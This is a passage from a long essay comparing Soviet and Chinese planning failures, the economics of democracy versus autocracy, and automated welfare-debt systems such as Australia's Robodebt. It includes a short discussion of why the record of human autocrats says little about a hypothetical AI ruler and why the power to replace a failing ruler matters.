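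That explanation is less certain than the slowdown itself. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008), Beare identified an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistical work and found that correcting it changed the results substantially. Easterly and Fischer published a reply.

The slowdown was easier to ignore than a famine, since no single year was bad enough to force a change. People inside the system proposed remedies, such as Kantorovich's prices based on scarcity and Glushkov's computer network, but the leadership never adopted either across the whole economy. A minister whose factories met their targets had little reason to want a different system, and customers who disliked a factory's goods could not put it out of business.

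In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government tried to stop the ratchet by setting targets for five years at a time. Linz explains that this failed because there was still no wholesale market, so managers depended on other factories to deliver their supplies, and because their bonuses still depended mainly on the yearly target. The system that Stalin's government had put together by the mid-1930s remained largely unchanged until the Soviet Union ceased to exist at the end of 1991.

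## China: the Great Leap famine and the one-child policy

In 1957 Mao Zedong warned Communist Party officials not to commit "Stalin's mistake", by which he meant taking so much grain that the peasants turned against the government. Two years later his government took so much that millions of peasants starved. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) recounts the warning and explains much of what caused the famine.

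In 1980, four years after Mao's death, the Chinese government limited most couples to one child. The limit was based on a calculation that was mathematically sound but aimed at a doubtful target, whereas the grain policy had relied on false or outdated harvest figures. The government abandoned the worst of the grain policy after about three years but kept the birth limit for thirty-five.

### From communes to famine

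In 1958, when four-fifths of China's population worked in farming, Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country in a few years. The party merged collective farms into much larger communes, closed private food markets, banned households from storing grain and had peasants eat in communal kitchens. Peasants earned nothing extra for working harder and could not leave to look for food elsewhere. If a commune's grain ran out, only the government could replace it.

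The campaign also reduced harvests. Officials moved workers and land from grain farming to projects such as steelmaking, and bad weather did further damage. Yet local leaders competed to announce record harvests, because anyone who reported an ordinary one looked half-hearted beside a neighbour who claimed a huge one. Before the Leap, many had hidden grain, much as Soviet factory managers hid how much they could produce. The leaders in Beijing therefore had reason to distrust reports of both plenty and shortage, but Mao and his followers mainly disbelieved the reports of shortage.

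Around November each year the state collected a fixed quota of grain from each area. Most of it fed the cities. The state kept some in reserve and exported some to pay for industrial equipment. Exports were only about 2 per cent of the national harvest in the late 1950s, but 2 per cent of the 1959 harvest in 19 of the 24 provinces would have fed about 13 million people for a year.

### Peng Dehuai's warning at Lushan

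The government had a chance to change course in time. In July 1959, at a leadership meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a private letter criticising the campaign's haste and exaggeration. Meng and colleagues describe Peng as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. The state did not collect that year's grain until four months later, and deaths did not peak until early 1960.

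Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading a clique against the party and replaced him as defence minister. The party then purged other "right opportunists". Earlier that year the leadership had begun to moderate the Leap, but after Lushan few officials dared to suggest doing so. Many leaders did not believe that harvests had fallen. Some blamed any shortfall on officials who had not enforced collective farming strictly enough, which made a poor harvest a reason to enforce it more strictly.

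Peng had noticed the mistake and told Mao, the one man with enough authority to admit it. Faster reporting from the villages would not have helped much at that point, since Mao already had a report.

### Why more people died where more grain grew

Estimates of the death toll range from the demographer Ansley Coale's 16.5 million to the historian Frank Dikötter's 45 million, with Judith Banister's at 30 million. As with the Soviet famine, the estimates differ partly because officials failed to register many deaths.

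Meng and colleagues examined whether China had simply run out of food, using figures that the government had corrected after Mao's death. Their study covered 19 provinces, which contained 77 per cent of the population.

| Harvest year | Harvest (million tons) | Share taken by the state | Grain left in the countryside (calories per person per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 133 | 15% | 2,802 |
| 1958 | 142 | 19% | 2,842 |
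| 1959 | 123 | 24% | 2,329 |
| 1960 | 106 | 19% | 2,168 |
| 1961 | 101 | 16% | 2,080 |

One estimate is that people needed an average of about 1,870 calories a day for heavy work and healthy childhoods, and about 800 to stay alive. The survival figure is very low, and the calculation counts all the grain left in the countryside as food, including what farmers had to keep for seed. But even after the disastrous grain collection of 1959, the average villager's share was well above 1,870 calories. Since people starved anyway, some places must have had far less than the average.

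Meng and colleagues then asked which places these were. They did not trust the harvest figures from the Leap, so they used other years to work out how a province's harvest depended on its temperature, rainfall, soil, land area and rural population. These factors explained 93 per cent of the variation in harvests. They used this relationship to estimate each province's harvest during the famine, and compared the estimate with deaths there.

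In ordinary years, provinces that grew more grain per head had neither more nor fewer deaths, but during the famine they had more. A province that grew twice as much grain per head as another had about 10 per cent more deaths. If people had starved because their own crops failed, the more productive provinces should have had fewer deaths. Political enthusiasm doesn't explain the pattern either, because the more productive provinces had not pursued the Leap more zealously.

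The death figures could also be false, so the researchers checked them against the 1990 census. A severe famine kills infants and prevents births, so a later census finds fewer people born in those years. Among 511 counties, those with the best soil and weather for grain had unusually few survivors born during the famine.

### How a fixed quota starves the best farmland

Meng and colleagues explain the pattern with an imaginary country of two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In a normal year region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. One year in five, both harvests are a fifth smaller. The government wants everyone to eat equally well on average, so it works out the expected harvests (240 tons for A and 163 for B) and sets quotas that would leave each region and the city with about 134 tons. It can't change the quotas after the harvest.

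| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | Gives 106 | Gives 29 | Receives 134 |
| Left in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In a bad year the country still grows 336 tons, enough to give each region 112 tons. But region A's harvest falls by 50 tons and region B's by 34, and A owes the same quota as before. People therefore starve only in A, which has the best farmland. If the government could cut A's quota to 88 tons and B's to 24, nobody would starve.

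False reports make this much worse. Suppose officials in region A exaggerate its harvests by a fifth, and the government believes them and sets quotas in the same way. A's quota rises to 138 tons, which leaves it with 112 tons in a normal year and only 62 in a bad one.

The real quotas could not follow the harvest because the government took more than a year to verify what an area had grown, so it based each quota on output from two or more years earlier. About seven men on the party's Standing Committee made almost every decision about grain, and Mao had cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year. A political purge in 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians.

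One advantage of a fixed quota was that local leaders could not lower it by falsely claiming that the harvest had failed. But the government achieved this by ignoring all recent harvest reports, including the true ones.

To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues estimated how much planners would have expected each province to grow, given its output two years earlier and its growth before that. Deaths were close to normal where the harvest met the expectation, and rose as it fell further short. They calculate that fixed quotas account for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. The figure is rough because it depends on estimates of what the planners expected. It also leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, such as the Leap's damage to farming and the government's favouring of cities.

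### Ambitious officials

In a 2011 study, the economists James Kung and Shuo Chen looked for another cause in officials' careers. Alternate members of the party's Central Committee ranked below full members and had more to gain from pleasing Mao. Kung and Chen found that provinces led by alternate members handed over more grain. Meng and colleagues report that this political zeal would explain about 16 per cent of the deaths.

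That number now deserves little weight. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warning that errors might make its core findings unreliable. The original data are unavailable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the line between the two grades, and found a larger difference in grain collection. It remains plausible that ambition made the famine worse, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

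### How the famine ended

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when a large share of the victims were already dead. It sent workers back from the cities to the farms and cut urban rations. Households could cook for themselves again and grow sweet potatoes on small plots, and officials sometimes ignored the black market in food. In 1961 the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more than it exported. It used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed more than 150 million people for a year. Much of that grain might have saved lives if the government had released it earlier.

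China's leaders made these changes because the deaths had become too numerous to deny, starving peasants could no longer farm properly, and the party's strongest support was in the countryside. No voter or court forced them to act. The state lowered its share of the harvest from a national peak of almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965, and China has had no famine since. Meng and colleagues think the leaders may have understood that quotas set in advance are safe only if they leave a margin for error.

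China corrected the policy but did not make it any safer to point out the next mistake. The government blamed the weather and corrupt local officials, and did not restore Peng's reputation until 1978, four years after his death. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a party conference in 1962 that human error had caused much of the disaster. He lost his post and died in custody during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's later campaign against his opponents in the party.

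The same state also greatly improved health. Its earlier public health measures helped prevent the epidemics that usually accompany a famine. Life expectancy was probably below 40 when the party took power in 1949 and reached 79.25 years in 2025, according to the business news outlet 第一财经's *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026). Xinhua's *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services* (2026) gives an infant mortality rate of 3.8 per 1,000 births. The economy grew very fast after 1978 and was still growing by 5 per cent in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). Much of that growth came after the state gave up some of its control, for example by returning farming to households, as it had briefly begun to do to end the famine.

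### A missile scientist's population target

Chinese families had already become much smaller before the government introduced the one-child policy. In the early 1970s, under the slogan "later, longer, fewer", the government pressed couples to marry later, to wait at least four years between births and to stop at two children in towns or three in the countryside. Women had almost six children on average around 1970, but only 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade, according to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015). Compulsion was already common. Local birth-planning workers kept records of women's menstrual cycles, and harassed those who became pregnant without permission until they agreed to an abortion.

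China's new leader, Deng Xiaoping, planned to quadruple income per head between 1980 and 2000, and in February 1980 he set a goal of no more than 1.2 billion people by 2000, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*. A given national income is larger per head when fewer people share it.

Song Jian, a missile scientist who had trained in the Soviet Union, produced the calculation that supported a one-child limit. He specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target by adjusting an input. An engineer who knows a missile's position and speed can calculate the thrust that will bring it to its target. Similarly, Song started from the number of people of each age and calculated the average number of children per woman that would bring the population to a chosen size a century later.

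The method needs only two rules, which a computer applies year after year:

women aged 31 next year = women aged 30 this year − those who die

girls born this year = share of babies who are girls × total births to women of every age

The first rule applies to every age, and the second depends on how many women there are at each age and how often they give birth. Small differences in family size compound quickly. If 100 women and their daughters have three children each, the women will have about 210 granddaughters, compared with about 24 if they all have one child each.

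According to *Population dynamics and control with imposed interbirth refractory periods* (Dessalles and Chou, 2020), Song found that a population of between 700 million and 1 billion after a hundred years would require a limit of one child per woman. China already had about a billion people when Song's group claimed that its best population around 2080 was 700 million or less. The equation Song solved was standard in population biology, but no equation could show that 700 million was the right number of Chinese people.

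The group had borrowed from *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. The study predicted that growth would exhaust the world's resources. Critics objected that its model made too little allowance for new technology and for people using less of whatever became scarce. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song modified this work "boldly and arbitrarily" to make the case for a one-child limit.

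### Who objected, and why the calculation won

Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a party school in Shanxi province, warned in 1979 that a one-child limit would age the population rapidly and leave each young couple with four elderly parents to support. He wanted couples to have their first child later, wait several years and then have a second. Other social scientists also preferred to space births out. From 1985 the government let Yicheng, a county in Shanxi, follow Liang's plan, but it did not allow all couples to have a second child for another thirty years.

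The alternative, a compulsory wait between births, was reasonable even by the planners' own standard. Dessalles and Chou added such a wait to the equation Song had used. With Chinese birth and death rates from 1980, the population eventually shrank if the wait was longer than about 20 months. This result is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that mothers don't hurry to have another child once the wait is over. When the researchers allowed for hurrying, the wait had less effect. But Song's calculation had the same weakness, because it ignored how families would respond to the one-child limit.

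In *Just One Child* (2008), Greenhalgh describes how a handful of aerospace engineers took over population policymaking. Song had access to computers and to powerful people. His patron was Qian Xuesen, the scientist whose advice Mao had trusted, according to UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). Leaders trusted defence scientists because their rockets worked, while Mao had suppressed much of Chinese social science. Computer results also looked free of politics after years in which ideology had settled every question. Song "wowed" the audience at key meetings with his projections, according to Marketplace's summary of Greenhalgh's account (2010).

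His curves looked far more exact than the data behind them, because China had not held a census since 1964. Few people in the room could rerun the calculation with a different target. A critic who pointed out that villagers needed sons to support them in old age had no projections of her own to present.

Whyte and colleagues consider Song less important. China's leaders had begun to consider a one-child limit in 1978, before they saw his projections, and the official newly in charge of birth control was pressing for it. In their account, the projections gave the leaders a respectable reason for a policy they already wanted. The two accounts are compatible, because a leader who wants a harsh policy may still need a scientific argument to win over colleagues.

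### What the policy did

Enforcement was most brutal in 1983, when the authorities carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of contraceptive coils. The next year, resistance in the countryside led the government to let couples in most rural areas have a second child if their first was a girl. It later made local party leaders responsible for the birth targets, and an official who missed them could lose a promotion however well the local economy was doing.

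Despite all this force, fertility rose and fell through most of the 1980s without a lasting decline. Part of the reason was a mistake in the policy. The government focused so much on the number of children that it neglected the rule about late marriage, and a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at first marriage dropped by about two years, which accounted for at least 16 per cent of the rise in fertility in 1981.

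Chinese officials say that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the number to a government study from the late 1990s, which drew a straight line through China's birth rates for 1950 and 1970 and extended it. The line reached 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998. In 16 other countries that had similar birth rates in 1970, the average had fallen to 22.0 by then. The study also counted from 1970, ten years before the policy began, and arrived at 338 million. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and credited all of it to the years after 1980.

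Whyte and colleagues think economic growth caused most of the decline after 1980, since South Korea, Taiwan and other neighbours reached very low fertility without compulsion. The demographer Daniel Goodkind disagrees. In *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (2017), he used the same 16 countries to estimate that China would have had about 520 million more people in 2015 if it had not limited births since the early 1970s. A comparison with Vietnam gave 360 million. His totals are larger partly because they run to 2015 and include the children that the people never born would have had.

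The disagreement is about how fast Chinese families would have shrunk if left alone. The 16 countries mostly grew more slowly than China, so comparing China with them probably overstates the policy's effect. But Goodkind's estimates are too large to dismiss, and the policy's cruelty doesn't rule out a large effect.

### Thirty-five years to reverse it

The famine was largely a mistake about means, since the leaders did not intend to starve the peasants who supported them. The one-child policy lasted much longer, partly because it was mainly a mistake about goals. Births stayed low, so the policy was succeeding by its own measure, and faster computers and honest statistics would have confirmed this every year. The policy harmed women whom officials forced to have abortions, parents who lost an only child, and future workers who would have to support many more old people. Hardly any of this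 harm appeared in the figures the party used to judge its officials.

Leading Chinese demographers petitioned the government in 2004 to relax the limit, and in 2012 photographs of a woman lying beside her dead baby after a forced abortion at seven months caused an outcry online. By then the birth-planning agency employed a large staff, and local governments collected fines from families with too many children. In 2013, after the working-age population had begun to shrink, the government merged the agency with the health ministry and let more couples have a second child. It ended the one-child policy in 2015. *China's Family Planning Policies and Their Labor Market Consequences* (2016) records that all couples could have two children from 1 January 2016. The government raised the limit to three in 2021.

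By then it was too late to undo much of the effect, because a girl who was not born in 1990 could not become a mother in 2020. Births fell from 14.7 million in 2019 (BOFIT, *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year*, 2026) to 7.92 million in 2025. The 2025 birth rate was 5.63 per 1,000 people (Global Times, *Nine provincial-level regions in China post birth rates above 7‰ in 2025*, 2026). Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) attributes the shortage of potential mothers partly to the one-child policy, though low birth rates elsewhere in East Asia suggest that births would have fallen a long way without it.

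NewsDay's *China's demographic alarms blare as births hit historic low* (2026) reports that the population shrank by 3.39 million in 2025, the steepest recorded fall outside the famine years. The government is now spending heavily to slow the decline, and pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three. In 2024 the United Nations projected that China would have about 630 million people in 2100. If that projection is right, the population will fall to Song's target a decade or two late.

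## Whether countries without elections grow faster or fail worse

The Soviet and Chinese famines show how badly a government without elections can fail, but not how often such governments do. A historian who picked Singapore instead would judge them much more kindly. Economists have tried to avoid relying on selected examples by comparing most of the world's countries over several decades, but they still disagree about whether democracies grow faster on average. They have better evidence that autocracies, meaning countries whose people can't vote their rulers out, have more extreme results, both good and bad.

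### Does democracy raise incomes?

Democracies are richer than autocracies, but that might be because wealth helps countries become or stay democratic. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares countries with themselves before and after a change of regime. It uses income figures for 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, and counts 122 moves to democracy and 71 away from it.

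Even this comparison can mislead, because dictatorships often fall during a slump and incomes tend to recover afterward whoever governs, so democracy could wrongly get the credit. They therefore predicted each country's income per head from its income in the previous four years, its usual level and the state of the world economy, and measured how far incomes in democracies exceeded the prediction.

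Democracy added about 0.8 per cent to income in its first year, and about 96 per cent of any gain carried over from one year to the next. The gains therefore pile up towards a limit:

long-run gain = first-year gain ÷ (1 − share carried over) = 0.787 ÷ (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 per cent

Most of this gain arrives within 25 to 30 years, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results when they compared new democracies with autocracies whose incomes had recently followed the same path. They also used regional waves of democratisation, reasoning that a country that follows its neighbours has probably not changed regime because of its own economy. This method gave a gain of about 25 per cent.

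The 21 per cent depends heavily on the share carried over. The original method assumes that a worldwide boom lifts every country equally and that all economies recover from shocks at the same speed. Pesaran and Smith (2026) reanalysed the same data without those assumptions in *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* and found that the long-run gain was almost three-quarters smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues had reported a similar fall in a footnote, after giving each country its own growth trend.

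| Estimate | First-year gain | Share carried over | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, main result | 0.79% | 96% | 21% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, separate trend for each country | 0.91% | 85% | 6% |
| Pesaran and Smith, countries respond differently to world growth | 0.95% | 84% | 6% |
| Pesaran and Smith, economies also recover at different speeds | 1.29% | 78% | 6% |

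The first-year gain is no smaller in the later rows, but it fades sooner. Pesaran and Smith's estimates are also uncertain enough that chance might explain them.

The choice of countries matters too. Eberhardt (2019), in *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, left out Turkmenistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan, which supply less than 1 per cent of the observations. The estimate based on regional waves then lost its statistical significance. Using a method that allows democracy's effect to differ between countries, Eberhardt found an average gain of about 12 per cent. A later paper, *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, put it at around 10 per cent. By contrast, Chen, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2019), in *Mastering Panel 'Metrics*, corrected two of the original methods for known biases and found substantially larger gains.

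Other economists doubt that democracy increases growth. The Living Library's *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth* summarises a study that asked 165 experts why particular countries had become democratic. Growth did not improve in countries that became democratic for reasons that had little to do with economic turmoil.

*Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita, 2025) argues that democracy has recently begun to slow economic growth. Narita used historical influences on today's regimes, such as the death rate of European settlers in each colony, to isolate differences in democracy that recent growth could not have caused. A country one standard deviation more democratic, about the difference between Mexico and Denmark, grew 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly between 2001 and 2019. Narita suggests that this happened because many democracies turned to populism and protectionism, which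 reduced trade and investment.

The size of this effect is hard to believe. Narita puts the United States and China three standard deviations apart, so the estimate implies that a Chinese political system would have added more than six percentage points to annual American growth. Settler deaths may also reflect diseases and other conditions that affect growth directly, though Narita's results changed little after allowing for some faulty historical measures. The study is a good reason not to assume that a benefit found in the twentieth century still exists. Overall, the research gives voters in a democracy no strong reason to expect either faster growth or a large loss of growth from giving up elections.

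### Growth that satellites can't see

Most of these comparisons rely on growth figures that governments publish, and a government with no free press or opposition can exaggerate them more easily. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) checked the figures against satellite measurements of light at night, which statistics offices cannot alter. The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute.

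Countries usually get brighter at night as their economies grow, but the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported income in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over twenty years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 49 per cent would appear to have grown by 70 per cent.

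The gap was larger where rulers had more to gain from exaggerating and where fewer institutions could stop them. This suggests exaggeration, although autocracies might use light differently for other reasons, such as having different industries. Exaggeration doesn't explain Narita's result, because Narita also found that night lights grew more slowly in more democratic countries.

### Why autocracies vary more

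Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, measured how much each country's growth varied from year to year in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. Growth was steadier in democracies in every decade. After they adjusted for differences such as geography and religion, democracy lowered the standard deviation of yearly growth (its typical distance from the average) by between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

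Part of this may come from how they classified countries. They counted a country as a democracy only if it had been one for the whole decade, so the other group included democracies that collapsed in an economic crisis and countries that became democratic halfway through one. The estimated difference was largest in the 1990s, when many formerly communist countries changed regime while their economies shrank drastically. Still, other researchers have found more variation among autocracies using different methods. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) found it over both short and long periods, in data on more than 180 states going back to 1789.

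One likely reason is that an autocrat's personal judgement matters more. This is hard to test, because a slump can bring down a ruler as easily as a ruler can cause a slump. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying rulers who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed more after these deaths than it does in ordinary years, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse, and the effect was strongest where rulers faced the fewest constraints. Jones and Olken estimate that a ruler one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Their sample included only about twenty democratic leaders, though, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect in democracies.

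### Two countries with the same average growth

Two countries can have the same average growth rate and end up with different incomes. Suppose both start with £10,000 per person. One grows by 3 per cent every year, while the other alternates between growing by 13 per cent and shrinking by 7 per cent, which also averages 3 per cent. Every two years the steady country multiplies its income by 1.03 × 1.03 = 1.061, and the erratic one by 1.13 × 0.93 = 1.051. The table adds a third country that grows quickly for 29 years and loses 30 per cent of its income in one year.

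| Country | Average growth | Income after 30 years | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3% | £24,300 | +3% |
| Erratic | 3% | £21,100 | −7% |
| One disaster | 3% | £22,700 | −30% |

As a rule of thumb, volatility reduces a country's compound growth rate by half the square of the standard deviation of its annual growth. The erratic country has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, so it loses about 0.5 percentage points of growth a year (0.10² ÷ 2 = 0.005). At a more ordinary 5 per cent, the loss is only about 0.13 points. The effect of volatility on compound growth is therefore a fairly minor argument against autocracy.

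Despite its disastrous year, the third country ends up richer than the erratic one, and someone looking only at its income after thirty years would think it had done reasonably well. But a family that could barely feed itself before that year might not have survived it.

### Sen on famine

Famine is a disaster of this kind. Amartya Sen claimed that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has had a substantial one. Famine rarely threatens more than a tenth of a country's people, and rulers are never among the hungry. Sen argued that rulers who face elections and opposition parties still suffer politically for a famine, and that they learn about hunger from newspapers early enough to act. Prevention is usually affordable, because a government can give the hungry paid work so that they can buy food. During a severe drought in the early 1970s, the Indian state of Maharashtra employed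 up to five million people on public works.

Sen mainly compared India with China. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947, while China had the Great Leap famine.

Yet Sen did not think that India had been governed better than China overall. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen noted that 12 in every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 7 in every 1,000 Chinese. In a country of 781 million people, that difference meant 3.9 million additional deaths a year. Every eight years, these additional deaths roughly equalled the number of people China had lost in the famine. Elections protected Indians much better against sudden hunger than against chronic hunger. Indian newspapers reported starvation, but they did not report the death of a child from diarrhoea after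 years of poor food, and no minister lost office over it.

The claim about famine also has possible exceptions. In 1988, under an elected government, famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in southern Sudan during a civil war. Hundreds or perhaps thousands starved in Malawi in 2002, after the government sold its grain reserves. In 2005 Niger's elected president dismissed reports of famine and said that his people looked well fed. Sen's defenders can reply that these were not fully functioning democracies, and that many of the Sudanese victims had no effective vote. But if every famine counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning, no evidence could refute the claim. It is safer to treat the claim as a strong tendency. Wealth may explain part of that tendency, since democracies are richer on average and rich countries of any kind seldom have famines.

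Democracies don't do better in every emergency. Narita found that more democratic countries had more excess deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2022, about 22 more per 100,000 people for each standard-deviation increase in democracy. Narita attributes this mainly to weaker and narrower restrictions at the start. Many autocracies keep poor records of deaths, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a government that can confine people to their homes without much argument may well have an advantage in the first weeks of an epidemic.

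### What successful autocracies share

Economic growth does not require free elections. Some of the fastest growth in history took place under governments that voters could not realistically remove. Singapore holds elections, but the same party has won all of them since 1959, and the country has become one of the richest in the world. South Korea industrialised under military-backed rulers between 1961 and 1987, then continued to grow as a democracy. China's rapid growth after 1978 lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty.

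Economic miracles under autocracy don't show that autocracy is a good bet. Imagine 100 autocracies, ten of which have an economic miracle, and 50 democracies, two of which do. Five in six of the miracles happen under autocracy, yet nine in ten autocracies never have one. A country considering autocracy needs the second figure, but the successes are much easier to remember.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) examines why some autocracies do better than others. It distinguishes personalist regimes, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalised ones, in which a party, an army or a legislature limits the ruler. Mobutu's Zaire was personalist, while Singapore and China after Mao were institutionalised. Between 1961 and 2010, growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year in democracies, 2.3 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4 per cent in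 personalist ones.

They then reran Acemoglu and colleagues' analysis with the two kinds of autocracy separated. Institutionalised autocracies did about as well as democracies in every version. Personalist regimes did significantly worse in three of the seven main comparisons. The results are mixed partly because personal rule is hard to measure, and researchers' lists of personalist regimes overlap only loosely and differ even on Mao.

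In *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), Besley and Kudamatsu argue that every autocrat depends on a group of supporters, such as senior party members or generals, which they call the selectorate. These supporters can force a ruler to govern well by removing one who doesn't, but will do so only if they expect to keep their own power afterwards. If they would fall with the ruler, they will defend even a terrible one. After Mao died, for instance, senior Chinese communists pushed aside his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, within five years, and the party stayed in control.

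This theory predicts that successful autocracies will replace their leaders more often, and Besley and Kudamatsu found that they do. When a leader died of natural causes, the selectorate in a successful autocracy could usually choose a successor without losing power. Successful autocracies had therefore kept something like the power of removal that Popper valued, but only for a small circle. It served that circle's purposes, which were not necessarily the public's. China's leaders, for example, kept the one-child policy through several orderly changes of leadership.

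### How far this applies to machines

No country in these studies had a machine ruler, and some of the reasons human autocrats do badly might not apply to one. Blattman and colleagues suggest that personalist rulers reward their cronies instead of paying for schools, discourage investment by making people fear the state will seize their property, start more wars, and choose loyal subordinates over able ones. An aligned AI system would have no cronies or family fortune, and no reason to fear a talented deputy. Evidence that personalist regimes grow more slowly is therefore a poor guide to how the average machine ruler would perform.

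The greater variation among autocracies is more relevant, because it seems to come partly from the lack of constraints on rulers. Nobody could limit the effects of a machine ruler's judgement, good or bad, and those effects could last longer because the ruler might never die. Suppose a ruler reduces growth from 3 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent. After ten years the country is about 14 per cent poorer than it would have been, and after fifty years it is 52 per cent poorer. A good ruler that added 1.5 points to growth could make the country about twice as rich after fifty years as it would otherwise have been, but extra growth could not bring back people who had died in a famine.

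A supporter of machine rule can answer that AI systems might be so much better than any human ruler that we can learn very little about them from statistics about humans. The data can neither rule this out nor support it, so the case for an AI ruler would have to rest on evidence about the AI itself.

The record of successful autocracies such as Singapore is a better argument for machine administration than for machine rule. If Besley and Kudamatsu are right, these countries prospered because somebody could replace a failing ruler and survive politically. That would still be possible under machine administration, but not under machine rule.

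## Automated welfare decisions whose errors lasted for years

During the 2010s, governments in Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Together, the software and officials wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money or committing fraud. All three places held free elections, their courts could overrule the decisions, and the people in charge could have switched the software off. Even so, the errors lasted from just under two years in Michigan to about fifteen in the Netherlands, and many victims waited years more for compensation.

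The software followed fixed rules or calculated simple risk scores, so it was far cruder than the AI some governments have since begun to try. But these systems are the nearest thing to a long trial of machine administration, because they made or guided decisions about real people for years, under ministers and managers who could have stopped using them.

### How Robodebt turned a correct claim into a debt

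Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. Australians on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The department checked these reports against tax records, which gave only a total for the year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the scheme spread a person's yearly pay evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the person had reported, the department inferred that they had hidden some of their earnings.

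Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July, when the tax year starts, until she loses her job at the end of December. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
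| Her actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | Not claiming | $500 |
| Benefit due if the average were true | Not claiming | $50 |

The scheme would calculate that she had received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850, although she owed nothing. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,435, almost everything she had received.

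Such errors don't cancel out, because people mostly claim benefits when they are earning least, so a yearly average tends to overstate what they earned while claiming. Averaging is also bad at catching people who cheat. Under the same rules, someone who claimed all year and hid $1,000 of earnings in each of three fortnights would owe $1,350, but averaging would put the debt at only $200. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for a later public inquiry, writes in The Conversation that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

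Before Robodebt, officials had occasionally used averages, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the pay was regular. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips from five or six years earlier. If they failed, or never saw the letter, the department could treat the average as fact. In trials in 2015, about 60 per cent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them.

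Before the scheme, staff had investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports.

### Five years of warnings

Before the scheme began, the government had reason to think it was unlawful. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts based on averages might not comply with the legislation. The same year, the Department of Human Services compared debts based on averages with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. Both facts appear in a summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Yet the proposal sent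 to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the method of calculating overpayments would not change.

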